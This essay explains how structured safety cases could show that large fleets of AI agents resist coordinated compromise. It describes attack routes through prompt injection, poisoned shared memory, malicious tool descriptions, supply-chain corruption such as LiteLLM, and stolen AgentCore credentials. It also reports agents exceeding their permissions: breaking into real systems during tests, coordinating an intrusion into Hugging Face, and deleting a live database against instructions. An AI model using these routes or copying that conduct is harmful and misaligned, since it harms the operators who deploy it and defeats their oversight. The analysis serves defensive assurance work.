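# Safety cases for showing that deployed AI agent fleets resist coordinated compromise

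## Safety cases, AI agents and coordinated compromise

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use in a stated setting. Engineers have written safety cases for nuclear plants, railways and air traffic for decades, and since 2024 AI developers and governments have tried to adapt the method to advanced AI. An organisation that runs large numbers of AI agents at once could use a safety case to argue that no attacker can take over many of them together and use them for a single purpose.

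### Agents, fleets and prompt injection

An agent is an AI model that takes actions through tools such as a browser, a code shell or an email account. *From Reactive Containment to Proactive Assurance* (Raftari, 2026) describes the software loop the model runs in, where the agent observes the state of its task, forms a plan, calls a tool, records the result and repeats. The model itself only produces text. The loop turns some of that text into commands, and how much harm a bad command can do depends on what the company has connected to the agent. ITPro's *After recent hacks, enterprises need to gain control of their own AI* mentions coding assistants that can write to a firm's repositories, automation that can change user accounts, agents with access to email, calendars and finance systems, and chains in which one agent hands work to the next.

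A fleet is all the deployed agents that a given safety case covers, with the model, software and services they share. For example, a firm might give each of its 5,000 employees an assistant to read mail and book meetings. In most respects that matter to an attacker, these assistants are a single system. They run on the same model weights (the numbers, learned in training, that determine how the model behaves), so an input that fools one copy may well fool the rest. They start from the same system prompt, the operator's standing instructions that precede every conversation. They call the same tools, may share a memory of notes from earlier tasks, and act through accounts that one group of administrators controls. Raftari argues that assurance should therefore cover the complete system, including identities, shared services and monitors, because a well-behaved model gives little protection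 if another component supplies an unsafe tool.

Prompt injection is text that someone places in material an agent reads so that the agent follows it as an instruction. For example, an employee might ask the assistant to summarise a recipe page whose owner has added a line asking any AI reader to finish with a rhyme about turnips. If the assistant adds the rhyme, nobody is worse off, but it has followed an instruction from the page's owner rather than the employee.

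This works because a language model receives everything as one stream of tokens, the word fragments it processes. No hard barrier separates the operator's instructions and the employee's request, which carry authority, from the recipe, which is only there to read. *Caging the Agents* (2026), a paper on securing agents in healthcare, concludes that prompt injection is a structural feature rather than a fixable bug. That is too strong if it means that models can never tell these kinds of text apart. *AgentDoG* (2026), which presents a diagnostic tool for unsafe agent behaviour, includes a case in which an agent spots an injected instruction in a tool's output and refuses it. In a second case, an agent recognises the instruction as malicious but later drifts into pursuing the attacker's goal anyway. An agent that resists once may not resist the next time, so a safety case has to account for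 some rate of failure.

An injection can persist through an agent's memory. *Caging the Agents* recounts a case documented by Shapira and colleagues, in which an agent let a non-owner help write a "constitution" for it. The agent's memory file linked to the document, which outsiders could still edit. Instructions disguised as holidays later appeared in the document, and the agent tried to shut down other agents, remove people from a chat server and send unauthorised emails.

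### A safety case from air traffic control

In January 2002, European controllers reduced the vertical separation between aircraft flying between 29,000 and 41,000 feet from 2,000 feet to 1,000. The change, called reduced vertical separation minimum (RVSM), made room for more traffic. Eurocontrol, the agency that coordinates European air traffic, wrote one safety case before the change and another after it, according to a paper for a conference of ICAO, the UN's aviation agency.

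The *claim* is what the case sets out to establish. Fowler (2008), in *EUR RVSM*, a set of training slides on the example, gives it as "RVSM is acceptably safe" and defines "safe" to mean that the risk of an accident is within a target level and no higher than before the change. The target for the vertical dimension was five accidents per billion flight hours. The *argument* breaks the claim into smaller claims and explains why they are together enough to establish it. The *evidence* supports the smallest claims. When African states planned the same change, ICAO's *AFI RVSM PISC Core Document* (2008) named a hazard assessment, a calculation of collision risk and the national safety plans as the main inputs. Fowler also asks for evidence that the evidence is trustworthy, which comes from the methods and tools used to produce it and the competence of the people who used them.

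A *defeater* is a specific reason why a claim, a piece of evidence or a step of the argument might fail. Eurocontrol's safety case for RVSM met a serious one within months. Ladkin (2002), in *Technical Note RVS-RR-02-03*, pointed out that the argument covered, at most, aircraft flying without collision-avoidance equipment, which issues instructions to climb or descend when another aircraft comes too close. Most aircraft in that airspace had to carry it. Sudden changes of height alter how aircraft behave when they fly closer together, so the equipment's effect needs its own argument. Ladkin considered the problem fundamental and did not think Eurocontrol could fix it quickly. A developer who tests a fleet of agents and then switches on a shared memory would be open to the same objection, because the tested system would differ from the deployed one.

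Eurocontrol could not quickly have shown that it met its target by counting collisions. At the time it handled about 8 million flights a year. At two hours each, those flights total 16 million flight hours, in which the target rate would produce 0.08 accidents, or one every twelve years or so. A few years without a collision would therefore be almost no evidence that the target holds. *The RVSM Pre-Implementation Safety Case*, a critique of Eurocontrol's argument, put the wait for usable statistics at 10 to 20 years. ICAO's African document adds that measuring collision risk against the target is not enough by itself to show that the change will be safe. Similarly, a test score is one piece of evidence, and someone still has to argue that the test resembles the real setting and covers everything important.

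A checklist falls short in a different way. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) stresses that a safety case has to explain why the system poses no unacceptable risk, whereas a checklist records that the developer followed certain practices. A company could truthfully tick "attacked our agents before release" and "installed a filter" and still run a fleet that one malicious email can compromise. The paper also assumes that the system is unsafe until a convincing argument shows otherwise, and it requires the case to state its scope, meaning the conditions under which the argument holds.

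### How the method reached frontier AI

Britain formally introduced the safety case for its nuclear industry in 1965, according to Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*. It was the alternative to the fixed design rules that energy, petrochemicals and transport had long relied on. After accidents between the 1960s and the 1980s, according to Buhl and colleagues, critics objected that developers could comply with such rules without ever assessing their own system as a whole. Buhl and colleagues concede that there is little empirical evidence that safety cases work, although most practitioners believe they do, and some critics say they create false confidence.

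Safety cases were extended to frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models, in 2024. That March, *Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2024) sorted the arguments a developer can make into four kinds: the AI cannot do the harm (inability), it could but restrictions stop it (control), it could but reliably will not (trustworthiness), or credible AI advisers vouch for it (deference). The paper applies these arguments to a "macrosystem", which is close to a fleet. Its example is OpenAI's millions of running copies of GPT-4, together with the human reviewers and procedures around them. The developer first divides the macrosystem into small subsystems, such as one agent and its monitor, and argues that each is safe. The developer then assesses what the subsystems might do in combination. A claim about coordinated compromise depends on this last step, which is the least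 developed, and Clymer and colleagues admit that their arguments are much harder to apply there. Their control argument, for instance, would require training a thousand AI systems to seize a mock company together.

Buhl and colleagues, most of them at the Centre for the Governance of AI, then described how a developer would write such a case, submit it to a reviewer and pass it to whoever decides on release. Also in 2024, the UK government's AI Safety Institute, since renamed the AI Security Institute, set up a research programme on safety cases. It acknowledged in *Safety cases at AISI* that nobody could yet build full safety cases for models much more advanced than those of the day, and promised "sketches" that would set out the arguments and the evidence they would need. Anthropic and Google DeepMind wrote versions of the idea into their safety policies. In October 2025, Bowman, Wagner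 and colleagues argued in *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* that the company's deployed models posed very little risk of sabotage, and published the argument with an outside review by the evaluator METR.

Some safety engineers have criticised the AI literature. Feakins and colleagues complain that it relies mostly on tests at the point of release, while in aerospace a system is safe to deploy because of engineering decisions made throughout its development, and testing is just one step. The complaint has some force for fleets, because whether one bad instruction can reach all 5,000 assistants depends a good deal on how someone set up the accounts and shared memory, long before anyone ran a test.

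### What counts as coordinated compromise

An agent is compromised when it acts on the aims of someone not entitled to direct it. Coordinated compromise occurs when many agents are compromised in the same period in a way that lets them serve one aim. The agents need not communicate with each other, because the attacker can plan the coordination. For example, an attacker could send the same doctored invitation to every assistant in a firm, causing each to forward its owner's calendar to the same address.

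A single hijacked agent is a less serious problem than coordinated compromise. A firm whose assistants read outside mail all day should expect one to be hijacked occasionally, and it can admit this in its safety case while still arguing that many agents will not be compromised together. The two problems overlap somewhat because one agent can act on others, as the agent with the editable constitution tried to do.

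The term also excludes attackers who run their own agents. Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report* (2026) describes groups that misused Claude models between December 2025 and August 2026, and Anderson's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* mentions a hacking group that divided a campaign among sub-agents to get past safeguards. Those agents obeyed the people who deployed them. The developer's remedy is to detect and ban malicious customers, which doesn't help a legitimate customer whose agents have started to obey someone else. The term does cover stolen accounts, because a thief who logs in as a thousand customers is directing other people's agents.

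Agents can also all make the same honest mistake. Raftari reviews security tests in which Anthropic's Claude models were told that they were working in an offline simulation, while a misconfigured environment gave them live internet access. Some of them broke into real systems, and in one case the fictional target shared its name with a real organisation. The Claude models' mistake may not have been entirely honest, as Anthropic itself found motivated reasoning in their behaviour. Google's Gemini entered the systems of three real organisations during tests in May 2026, and Google said that the model had believed they were in scope. No outsider directed these models, or the OpenAI agents that coordinated among themselves to break into the AI platform Hugging Face in July 2026. A shared mistake and a coordinated compromise can both start with one fault that reaches many agents, but in a shared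 mistake no attacker chooses when the agents act or profits from the result.

### Why an attacker changes the argument

Suppose one document in a million makes an assistant misbehave. If documents arrive by chance and the fleet reads a million a day, the firm can expect about one failure a day, in one assistant, at an unpredictable time. An attacker who finds such a document can send it to all 5,000 assistants on the same morning. The failure rate from the firm's tests, though accurate for documents that arrive by chance, doesn't predict how many assistants would fail in such an attack.

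The RVSM calculation could rely on averages because errors in aircraft height are not aimed at the busiest crossing. Attackers, however, look for the weak point, and they can watch how a defence responds, try again, and target whatever the argument left out. Clymer and colleagues note that users may together spend more effort on finding jailbreaks (prompts that get a model to break its rules) than the evaluators spent before release. The strength of evidence from failed test attacks therefore depends on how good the testers were. UK AISI asks for a separate argument that the testers were capable and had good reason to try hard, which applies Fowler's idea of evidence about evidence to AI testing.

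As Feakins and colleagues point out, engineers have traditionally kept safety cases and security cases separate. The two fields still differ considerably despite efforts to join them. A fleet needs both kinds of case because its servers and updates fail by accident as well as through deliberate attack, and ordinary safety engineering methods remain sound for the accidents.

### What developers have published

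As of December 2026, no one appears to have published a full safety case claiming that an entire fleet of AI agents resists hijacking. A brief search that month of research papers, company documents and news reports found none, but a company could have an unpublished one.

The closest thing to such a safety case is a passage in Anthropic's *Risk Report* (February 2026) about whether misaligned aims could spread among copies of Claude Opus 4.6 inside the company. A copy that wanted to recruit others would have to use plain-text channels, such as code changes and internal messages, that employees or automatic monitors watch. If a large piece of unusual text reached hundreds of copies over a few days, a human operator would probably see it. Most routes to catastrophe need at least a few days to become irreversible, so the company could probably stop the spread in time. This resembles a safety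 argument for a fleet and is reasonable for the danger it addresses, but that danger starts with the model. Anthropic says that its safeguards could be somewhat less effective against a competent human who had poisoned the training data with detailed instructions for coordinating, and that its automatic monitors do not cover deployments to outside customers, where outsiders can most easily reach agents.

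A second Risk Report followed in August 2026. It is 186 pages long and models misalignment risk more formally, according to the blog post *Making sense of the misalignment risk model*. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that the company raised its rating of that risk from very low to low.

Other recent work supplies parts of a safety case. A companion volume to Singapore AISI's *Singapore Consensus 2026* (2026) lists adversarial resilience and multi-agent stability among ten principles for managing agents, but a safety case would still have to argue that a particular fleet meets them. *Organising Trajectory Evidence for Language-Model Agent Assurance* (2026) describes a way to record evidence that ties each piece to the deployment it came from and does not let it count for another. Under that rule, a firm with 5,000 assistants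 could not rely on another firm's good test results, even if both ran the same model.

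## How many agents can be taken over at once

An attacker can try to take over many agents by corrupting something they all load, putting the same hostile text in front of them, using one hijacked agent to reach others, or seizing control of the management layer (the accounts, permissions, update channels and orchestration software a company uses to run its fleet). Each route requires different access and breaks a different assumption in the safety case.

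| Route | Access the attacker needs | Agents that one success reaches | Speed | Assumption that fails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Corrupted shared component | Power to change a package, tool, prompt template or set of weights | Every agent that loads it | Minutes to days, depending on when agents update | The software in use is the software that the developer tested |
| Shared hostile content | A web page or an email address | Some fraction of the agents that read it | As fast as agents read it | Agents fail one at a time, by chance |
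| Spread between agents | Control of one agent whose output others use | Depends on how many others it converts, and they convert in turn | Seconds per step by message, longer through stored notes | An agent that is safe alone is safe in company |
| Management layer | An administrator's account, or an agent with similar powers | Every agent under that account | As fast as a command | The operator alone controls permissions, monitors and the off switch |

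*Security Considerations for Multi-agent Systems* (Nguyen, Ndebugre and Arremsetty, 2026) gives a much longer list of threats. It used an AI model to propose about 1,700, organised them into 193, and scored 16 published security frameworks against those. No framework reached "majority coverage" of any category, but the best scored 65.3% overall, so the threshold for "majority" must be stricter than the word suggests. The categories are mostly technical mechanisms, such as memory poisoning and data leakage, whereas a claim about a whole fleet depends more on how one successful attack leads to many.

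### Corrupting something the agents share

On 24 March 2026, attackers published two malicious versions of LiteLLM, a free software package that lets a program use many companies' language models through one interface. CrewAI, DSPy, Microsoft GraphRAG and dozens of other agent frameworks depend on it, according to *Prompt injection still drives most agentic AI security failures in production*, a Help Net Security article about a report by the security project OWASP. *Security Townhall Updates* (Dholakia and Jaff, 2026), LiteLLM's own account, traces the attack to a security scanner called Trivy, which attackers had already corrupted. LiteLLM's build system ran Trivy without specifying a version, and the corrupted scanner gave the attackers the credentials for publishing LiteLLM releases. They never changed LiteLLM's main source code, so a customer who reviewed it would have found nothing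 wrong.

The malware collected cloud credentials, login keys and other secrets from each machine and sent them to the attackers. One of the two versions ran during installation, before anyone had started the program that needed it.

Reports differ on how many times the malicious packages were downloaded. The *Incident Report* (2026) from PyPI, the public index that distributes Python packages, counts more than 119,000 downloads in the 2 hours 32 minutes between upload and quarantine. FutureSearch's *LiteLLM Hack* counts 46,996 downloads in 46 minutes, and Dholakia and Jaff also say the packages were live for about 40 minutes. The OWASP report gives nearly 47,000 downloads in three hours, which seems to combine the smaller count with the longer period. PyPI's figures are probably the best because it carried out the quarantine. By either count, the malicious versions were downloaded roughly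 800 to 1,000 times a minute.

Download counts are a poor guide to the number of agents affected. An automated build may download the same package many times a day, while a single download may go into the software image from which a firm starts all 5,000 of its assistants. A firm's exposure depended largely on whether it had pinned the version it installed. FutureSearch examined 2,337 packages that rely on LiteLLM and found that 2,054 (88%) would have accepted a malicious version. This percentage isn't the share of assistants a typical firm would have lost, because a firm that starts all its assistants from one image would have lost either all of them or none.

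The OECD's *LiteLLM AI Supply Chain Attack Exposes 2,500+ Organizations Worldwide* (2026), a machine-written entry in an incident database, also gives a figure of 434,000 software pipelines. The attackers stole secrets, and none of these accounts describes them steering anyone's agents. But code that can read every secret on an agent's machine could probably also have changed the agent's instructions, so the incident is still good evidence of how far and how fast a takeover could spread.

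The incident is weaker evidence about how quickly defenders would notice. FutureSearch found the malware after a plugin in an AI coding tool pulled in the package and the machine crashed, because a bug made the malware keep starting new copies of itself. A safety case that treated two and a half hours as the normal time to detection would rely on attackers making mistakes. PyPI recommends waiting a few days before installing any new release, which would have kept this malware out, but waiting works only if somebody else finds the problem in that time. The OWASP report also describes postmark-mcp, a tool package for agents whose author published fifteen clean versions before adding a line that leaked data.

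Similar attacks continued in May 2026, when attackers published malicious versions of more than 170 packages on npm, the main JavaScript package index, and of AI developer Mistral's Python library, according to LiteLLM's *Security Update*. Corrupted model weights would reach further than any of these packages, because every customer of the model's developer runs them. However, the attacker would need access to the developer's systems or a way to poison its training data.

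An attacker can compromise several agents at once by putting plain-text instructions in the description of a tool they share. Zenity Labs' *Inside the Agent Stack* describes a test in which security researchers placed a malicious tool server behind a gateway that several agents used. The tool's description contained instructions to call it at the end of every interaction and send it the user's request and the agent's reply. One of the affected agents was a finance chief's personal assistant, and the attack required no change to its code.

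Even an accidental bug in shared software can expose a whole fleet. The Hacker News' *AWS, Google, and Vercel Agent Flaws Let Attackers Trigger Tools* (2026) reports that agent software from three companies did not check that a tool request had come from the model. An attacker could forge a request, and in several of the attacks the software ran the tool without calling the model at all. Testing whether a model refuses bad instructions would not reveal this weakness. The access required ranged from an ordinary login, for Amazon's service, to code already running inside the agent's sandbox, for Vercel's. All three companies issued fixes. On 5 August, however, a similar shortcut remained in Strands, the open-source code that Amazon's service reportedly uses. Whether an outsider can exploit it depends on how each application handles incoming messages.

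### Showing many agents the same hostile content

An attacker needs the least access to use hostile content, since anyone can publish a web page or send an email. Suppose all 5,000 assistants read the same industry newsletter one morning, and an injection hidden in it works one time in fifty. On average it hijacks 100 assistants, but because they are all copies of one model, the actual number could be close to zero or 5,000. The attacker has more control over timing with email, which assistants may read on arrival, than with a web page, which each assistant visits only when a task leads there.

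People are already planting such text on web pages. According to Help Net Security's *Indirect prompt injection is taking hold in the wild*, Google searched an archive that takes in 2 to 3 billion web pages a month, including blogs, forums and comment sections but not social media. Some of the injections it found were pranks, such as an instruction to tweet like a bird. Others were meant to steal access keys or delete the user's files. Malicious injections grew by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026, though the base may have been small, and the figure measures content on pages rather than hijacked agents.

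The security company Forcepoint searched the web separately and found one page with complete instructions for a PayPal payment, written for agents that can spend money. Another injection appeared on many sites and looked like a test of which AI systems would obey. Neither company found a sophisticated, coordinated campaign, though Forcepoint thought the reuse of templates across sites pointed to organised tools rather than lone experimenters.

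Searching public web pages is a poor way to find the attacks that would matter most to a particular firm. An attacker trying to take over that firm's 5,000 assistants would more likely email the malicious text or put it in a shared document, and Google's archive would include neither. The lack of evidence for sophisticated campaigns in early 2026 is therefore only mildly reassuring.

Later reports show capable criminals using the technique. Help Net Security's *One runaway AI agent racked up a $50,000 cloud bill* reports that in March 2026 Mandiant, Google's incident-response company, responded to break-ins by a group called TeamPCP, which used prompt injection against AI coding assistants and AI-based security scanners. The group also stole AI companies' credentials and data. The article does not describe a single text that hijacked many agents at once.

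### Passing a compromise from one agent to the next

A hijacked agent can compromise any agent that reads its messages or shares a memory with it. An attacker needs to hijack only one agent directly, and the total number compromised depends on how many more each hijacked agent compromises. Researchers have begun to measure this spread in the laboratory using self-copying prompts.

Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, tried a simpler version on a demonstration application for Amazon's Bedrock, a service for building AI software. In the application, a supervisor agent hands work to three specialist agents, which forecast energy use, advise on solar panels and manage peak demand. The researchers identified the specialists and sent attack text to the ones they chose, which acted on it. Amazon suggested turning on Bedrock's own filter for prompt attacks, and Unit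 42 confirmed that the filter stopped all of these attacks. Four agents are too few to show how far a compromise would spread through thousands.

Compromise that spreads between agents undermines a safety case built from evidence about individual agents and their monitors. A developer can show that an agent and its monitor reliably refuse instructions from outside the fleet, but the fleet may still be vulnerable if the agent follows the same instructions when another agent in the fleet sends them. The developer would need separate evidence about which instructions agents accept from each other.

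A compromise can also spread through stolen credentials, without manipulating a second model. PyPI describes a cycle in which attackers steal publishing credentials from one software project, use them to corrupt the next, and collect more credentials from everyone who installs it. Attackers compromised LiteLLM this way after Trivy. Datadog Security Labs traced the campaign through npm, Trivy's owner Aqua Security and the security company Checkmarx before it reached LiteLLM and telnyx, a telephone-software package. Agents also hold credentials, and what a thief can do with them depends on each agent's permissions.

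### Gaining the management layer

Two research teams found that one agent's credentials gave access to all the others on AgentCore, the part of Amazon's Bedrock where companies run agents. Amazon's starter toolkit automatically created a role, or set of permissions, for each new agent. In April 2026, Unit 42 reported that these permissions applied to every AgentCore agent in the customer's account. An agent that answered questions about holiday leave could start the payroll agent, read its memory or download its software.

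The only real obstacle to reading another agent's memory was having to know a long identifier. Unit 42 showed that a hijacked agent could find this identifier by downloading the target's software image. The hijacked agent could then read or rewrite the target's conversation history.

Unit 42 told Amazon about the roles in November 2025. Amazon's security team agreed that they did not follow the principle of least privilege, which gives each agent only the permissions its job needs. The team said the roles "should never be used in a production system". Amazon added a warning to its documentation that the roles were for development and testing. Unit 42's article mentions no change to the roles themselves.

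The security company Zenity published a related attack on 8 October 2026. *AgentCorruption* (Cornelißen, 2026), a German account of the work, reports that the attacker needed only to chat with one public agent. The researchers built a simple test agent and asked it to fetch its temporary AgentCore credentials and send them to an outside server, which it did. The credentials also worked outside Amazon's platform. Because of the broad default role, they gave access to all the AgentCore agents in the same account and region, along with their private conversations and the keys to connected services.

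Zenity also planted entries in other agents' long-term memory with instructions to fetch commands from an attacker-controlled address before every reply. These entries remain after the stolen credentials expire, which happens within hours, so an operator who only cancelled the credentials would still have a fleet that followed the attacker's commands.

Amazon fixed the problem in stages. Zenity reported the credential theft on 25 December 2025 and the broad role on 12 January 2026. In February, Amazon moved AgentCore to a stricter version of the service that issues credentials, which made the theft harder. It closed the first report in April as "informative". When Zenity checked on 22 June, the role had not changed. By 29 September, the role no longer let an agent start other agents, read private conversations or fetch secrets from Amazon's password store. Amazon disputes that this was a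 vulnerability, and a spokesman called Zenity's findings "expected and documented behavior".

Amazon is right that it had documented the behaviour, but this adds little to a safety case because it doesn't show that anyone followed the warning. Firms in a hurry often keep the default. A firm making a safety case would need to list the permissions that each of its deployed agents actually holds, including agents set up before Amazon narrowed the role. Both attacks were demonstrations by researchers, so they show what an attacker could have done but aren't evidence that criminals have taken over a fleet.

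The number of agents at risk depends on how the firm arranges its accounts. If all 5,000 assistants share one account and region, one leaked credential could have exposed all of them. With 50 separate accounts of 100 assistants each, it would have exposed 100, provided that no permission crossed between accounts. ITPro's *Trust and security top of mind* (2026) reports that in December 2026 Amazon announced a service that gives every agent and sub-agent its own verifiable identity. This should make it easier to see which agent did what, but a separate identity limits the damage only if someone also attaches narrow permissions to it.

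An attacker who gets into an administrator's account is in a stronger position than either research team was. They may be able to push a new system prompt to the whole fleet, switch off the monitors and remove the staff who would respond. If a safety case relies on the operator to notice trouble and stop the agents when the first defence fails, this attacker could defeat both the first defence and the fallback.

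### Who might attack

A lone criminal can plant a web page, send emails or chat with a public agent. At the start of 2026, a chat was enough to begin an attack on every agent in an account using the default settings of Amazon's AgentCore, though the later steps took some knowledge of Amazon's cloud.

An organised group can compromise a chain of suppliers, as the LiteLLM attackers did over several weeks. Datadog attributes that campaign to TeamPCP, while the OWASP report attributes it to hackerbot-claw, an autonomous attack program, and claims that the program needed no human direction after launch. If that is right, such attacks may soon require much less skill. Google's threat researchers have also reported a criminal who planned large-scale break-ins using an attack developed with help from AI. The distinction between a lone criminal and an organised group is therefore a weak basis for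 a safety case.

States can do all of this and can also wait longer before they attack. A state agency could find a flaw in a widely used agent framework and keep it secret for two years, or get someone hired at the company that maintains the framework. No firm can reproduce this in a test before release. A safety case that covers criminals but not states can still be useful, as long as this limit is explicit and whoever approves the fleet accepts it.

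Insiders can skip most of the steps an outside attacker must take. An administrator already controls the management layer, and a developer who maintains the shared prompt template can change what every assistant does with one edit. Insiders may also know what the monitors look for. Testing the agents' resistance to hostile text doesn't show whether the fleet is protected against insiders. The relevant evidence is how many people must approve a change to the whole fleet and whether anyone can approve their own.

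The best-known state campaign involving AI agents was misuse rather than coordinated compromise. In November 2025, Anthropic reported that a Chinese state-sponsored group, which it labelled GTG-1002, had used Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, to try to break into about thirty organisations. The agents did most of the practical work, and a few of the break-ins succeeded. The group got past Claude's refusals partly by pretending to carry out legitimate security tests. The campaign would have been coordinated compromise if the group had taken over the targets' own agents, but it directed agents that it had set up itself.

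Mandiant's testers used a similar pretence in a case that does count as compromise. They told a client's internal AI assistant, which managed the client's code, that it was taking part in an authorised security test, and the assistant copied sensitive code to an outside account that the testers controlled. The client had agreed to the exercise, but the assistant could not confirm that, so it was following people whom its owner had not entitled to direct it. GTG-1002 is still useful to a fleet's defenders as evidence about their opponents, because a group that can run many agents of its own can also use them to probe someone else's.

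### When nobody is attacking

Agents can lead one another to take unauthorized actions without any outsider involved, as OpenAI's agents did in the Hugging Face break-in. For example, one agent might find that it can finish a task faster by using a colleague's login and leave a note about it in shared memory. Other agents might take the note for accepted practice and do the same, so the behavior can spread to every agent that reads the memory.

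Harmful behaviour that spreads between agents without an attacker falls outside the definition of coordinated compromise, but it follows the same paths as a compromise that spreads this way, and some of the same evidence applies. If an assistant has no permission to use a colleague's login, it makes little difference whether a criminal or another assistant suggested using it. The OWASP report makes this argument using a 2025 case in which a coding assistant at the software company Replit deleted a live database despite explicit instructions to change nothing. Nobody had attacked the assistant, but an attacker using prompt injection would have relied on the same permissions.

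Other defences carry over less well. A filter that looks for hostile text may pass the note about the login, which looks like ordinary advice between colleagues, and every account involved is legitimate. People may also have little time to step in. In a case Mandiant describes, a simple fault left a single accounting agent stuck in a loop, and it made more than 15,000 calls to outside services in under an hour, at a cost of about $50,000. An operator whose safety case covers only attacks should say so plainly, because a customer who hears that the fleet "resists coordinated compromise" will probably assume that the claim also covers agents that lead each other into mistakes.

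## Stating the claim and breaking it into parts

No safety case can establish the simplest claim an operator could make, that nobody can hijack its fleet, because one successful attack would refute it and nobody can list every attack in advance. If an operator had 100,000 office agents that each read 50 outside documents a day, and only one document in a billion hijacked its reader, the operator should still expect a hijacked agent about every 200 days.

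A more useful, quantitative claim is that, against attackers of class A, the probability in a year that more than a fraction f of N agents is compromised before containment at time T is below p. The time T runs from the first compromise until the operator has ended the attack's spread and effects.

A fictional company runs 100,000 office agents that read mail, book meetings, edit shared documents and buy supplies. It might claim that outsiders, up to the level of an organised criminal group, have less than a 1% chance in any year of compromising more than 1,000 agents (f = 1%) before the company contains the attack, and that containment will take no more than two hours. An incident with 12 hijacked agents would be consistent with this claim, and one with 1,500 would count against it. Testers can look for an attack that compromises more than 1,000 agents, and a drill can show whether two hours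 is realistic. The 1% annual chance allows one such incident a century on average, so the company can't check it by waiting and has to argue for it from smaller claims that it can check.

*Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (Barrett, Fox and colleagues, 2025) describes a trade-off between absolute and numerical claims. A developer can claim that its system poses no risk but have little confidence in the argument, or claim that the risk is below some figure and have more confidence.

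### Choosing the numbers

The number of compromised agents matters mainly because of the harm they can do. Ten hijacked agents that can approve payments might do more damage than a thousand that can only move meetings. The company should therefore start from a loss it must not exceed, say $10 million, and work back to f. If a compromised agent can do at most $10,000 of damage before containment, 1,000 agents can do $10 million, which gives f = 1%. If the company later lets each agent do up to $50,000 of damage, f has to fall to 0.2%, even though the agents are no easier to hijack. The main claim would be better stated as a limit on loss, with f kept as a figure that engineers can measure. Some harms, such as leaked private mail, have no obvious price and need separate limits.

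The time limit T depends on how fast the harm happens. In August 2012, faulty software at the trading firm Knight Capital sent more than four million orders to the market in 45 minutes and lost over $460 million, so a two-hour limit would have been too long. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2026) uses this example in examining Google DeepMind's argument that its Gemini 2.5 Pro model could not cause severe harm by secretly pursuing its own aims. Knight Capital had no attacker, and the reviewers cite it to show that one bad change through a privileged channel can do severe damage without any skill at concealment. Security engineers can measure containment time in drills, but they need to know what the agents can spend or send to judge whether it is short enough.

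Choosing p means deciding how much risk is acceptable, and the people who built the fleet shouldn't do that alone. Feakins and colleagues want regulators, users and developers to make that decision, with a named "risk owner" accountable for accepting the remaining risk. British safety regulation also requires risk to be "as low as reasonably practicable", so the owner must keep reducing it until the cost of reducing it further is grossly disproportionate to the gain. Under that rule, a company that had already met its 1% target would still have to fix any weakness it could fix cheaply.

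DeepMind has written that society, rather than DeepMind, should decide which harms count as severe. The reviewers of its safety case answered that, until society agrees, a developer has to say what scale of harm its case covers, because nobody can review a claim about undefined harm. They defined severe harm as a single incident that causes losses above $1 billion, 100 to 1,000 deaths, or thousands of casualties. They seem right that a definition is needed, but theirs would be far too lax for an office fleet, where a $1 million loss could ruin a customer.

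The claim must also define the fleet. DeepMind's reviewers could not tell whether "AI model" included the model's tools, memory and guardrails, or whether "internal deployment" meant a few teams or all of Google's roughly 185,000 employees. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* (2026), a framework for AI systems with physical bodies, recommends naming the model and system versions, the tasks, the tools, the operating conditions, who has authority over the system, and the acceptable risk. The office company would need to add its agents' permissions and shared memories to this list.

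### Drawing the argument

Safety cases for real systems are too long to follow as plain prose. *Automating Quality Assessment with NLP of LLM-Generated Defeaters* (2026) draws on a 317-node case for a car's adaptive cruise control and a 506-node case for the system that protects CERN's Large Hadron Collider, where each node is a box in the diagram of the argument. Engineers usually draw such arguments as trees, using either claims-arguments-evidence (CAE) or goal structuring notation (GSN). The safety consultancy Adelard developed CAE and explains it in *Claims, Arguments and Evidence (CAE)*. GSN is common in the British armed forces. Feakins and colleagues cite evidence from 2014 that three quarters of UK military aircraft had a safety case written in it.

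| CAE | Nearest equivalent in GSN | Example from the office fleet |
|---|---|---|
| Claim | Goal | A hijacked agent cannot spend more than $10,000 in two hours |
| Argument | Strategy | Agents can spend only through the purchasing tool, so a limit in that tool limits all their spending |
| Evidence | Solution | The report of a test in which engineers tried to exceed the limit |
| Side-claim | Justification or assumption | No agent holds a password for any other payment system |
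| Description of the system | Context | The list of tools and permissions on the day of the test |

CAE also has names for the steps that connect one box to the next, and Barrett and colleagues use three of them. Decomposition splits a claim into smaller claims, evidence incorporation connects a claim to a document or test result, and substitution replaces a claim with another that is easier to check. The office company makes a substitution when it replaces "the attack costs less than $10 million" with "the attack compromises fewer than 1,000 agents". Each step needs a side-claim that says why it is valid. Here, the side-claim is that 1,000 compromised agents can't do more than $10 million of damage. Once the company has written that down, a reviewer knows to check what the agents can spend.

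Reviewers can raise defeaters against any part of the tree. Suppose the company claims that hijacked agents can't overspend and cites its engineers' test. A reviewer could rebut the claim directly by finding an agent that spent $30,000. The reviewer could also undermine the evidence by showing that the engineers gave up after an hour, or undercut the step from evidence to claim by noting that they tested one agent at a time. The SCSC Assurance Case Working Group's *GSN Community Standard* (2021) added provisions for showing such challenges in the same diagram as the argument.

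A tidy diagram can still contain a bad argument. Feakins and colleagues object to a published AI safety case template because it attaches evidence directly to the claim that a system poses no risk of novel cyberattacks, without explaining why that evidence is enough.

### Five smaller claims

The office company can break its main claim into five smaller ones. The first is that *entry is hard*, meaning that outsiders rarely hijack an agent with hostile content and no single text works on more than a small share of the fleet. The evidence would come from red-teamers who send mail, documents and web pages to a copy of the fleet and revise their attacks after each failure. The most useful result is how much skilled work they need to find an attack that hijacks more than 1% of the agents. The percentage of old attacks that the agents resisted is less useful, since real attackers will look for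 new ones. The strongest defeater is that all 100,000 agents run the same model, so an attack the testers missed could work on nearly all of them.

The next part of the claim is that *shared causes are protected*, meaning that no outsider can change the packages, prompts, model weights or management layer that the agents share. The company would need a list of these components and of everyone who can change them, proof that each change to the whole fleet requires two people's approval, and records showing that updates reach 1% of the agents a day before the rest. The strongest defeater is a component missing from the list. For example, few of LiteLLM's customers would have listed the security scanner that attackers used to get into LiteLLM.

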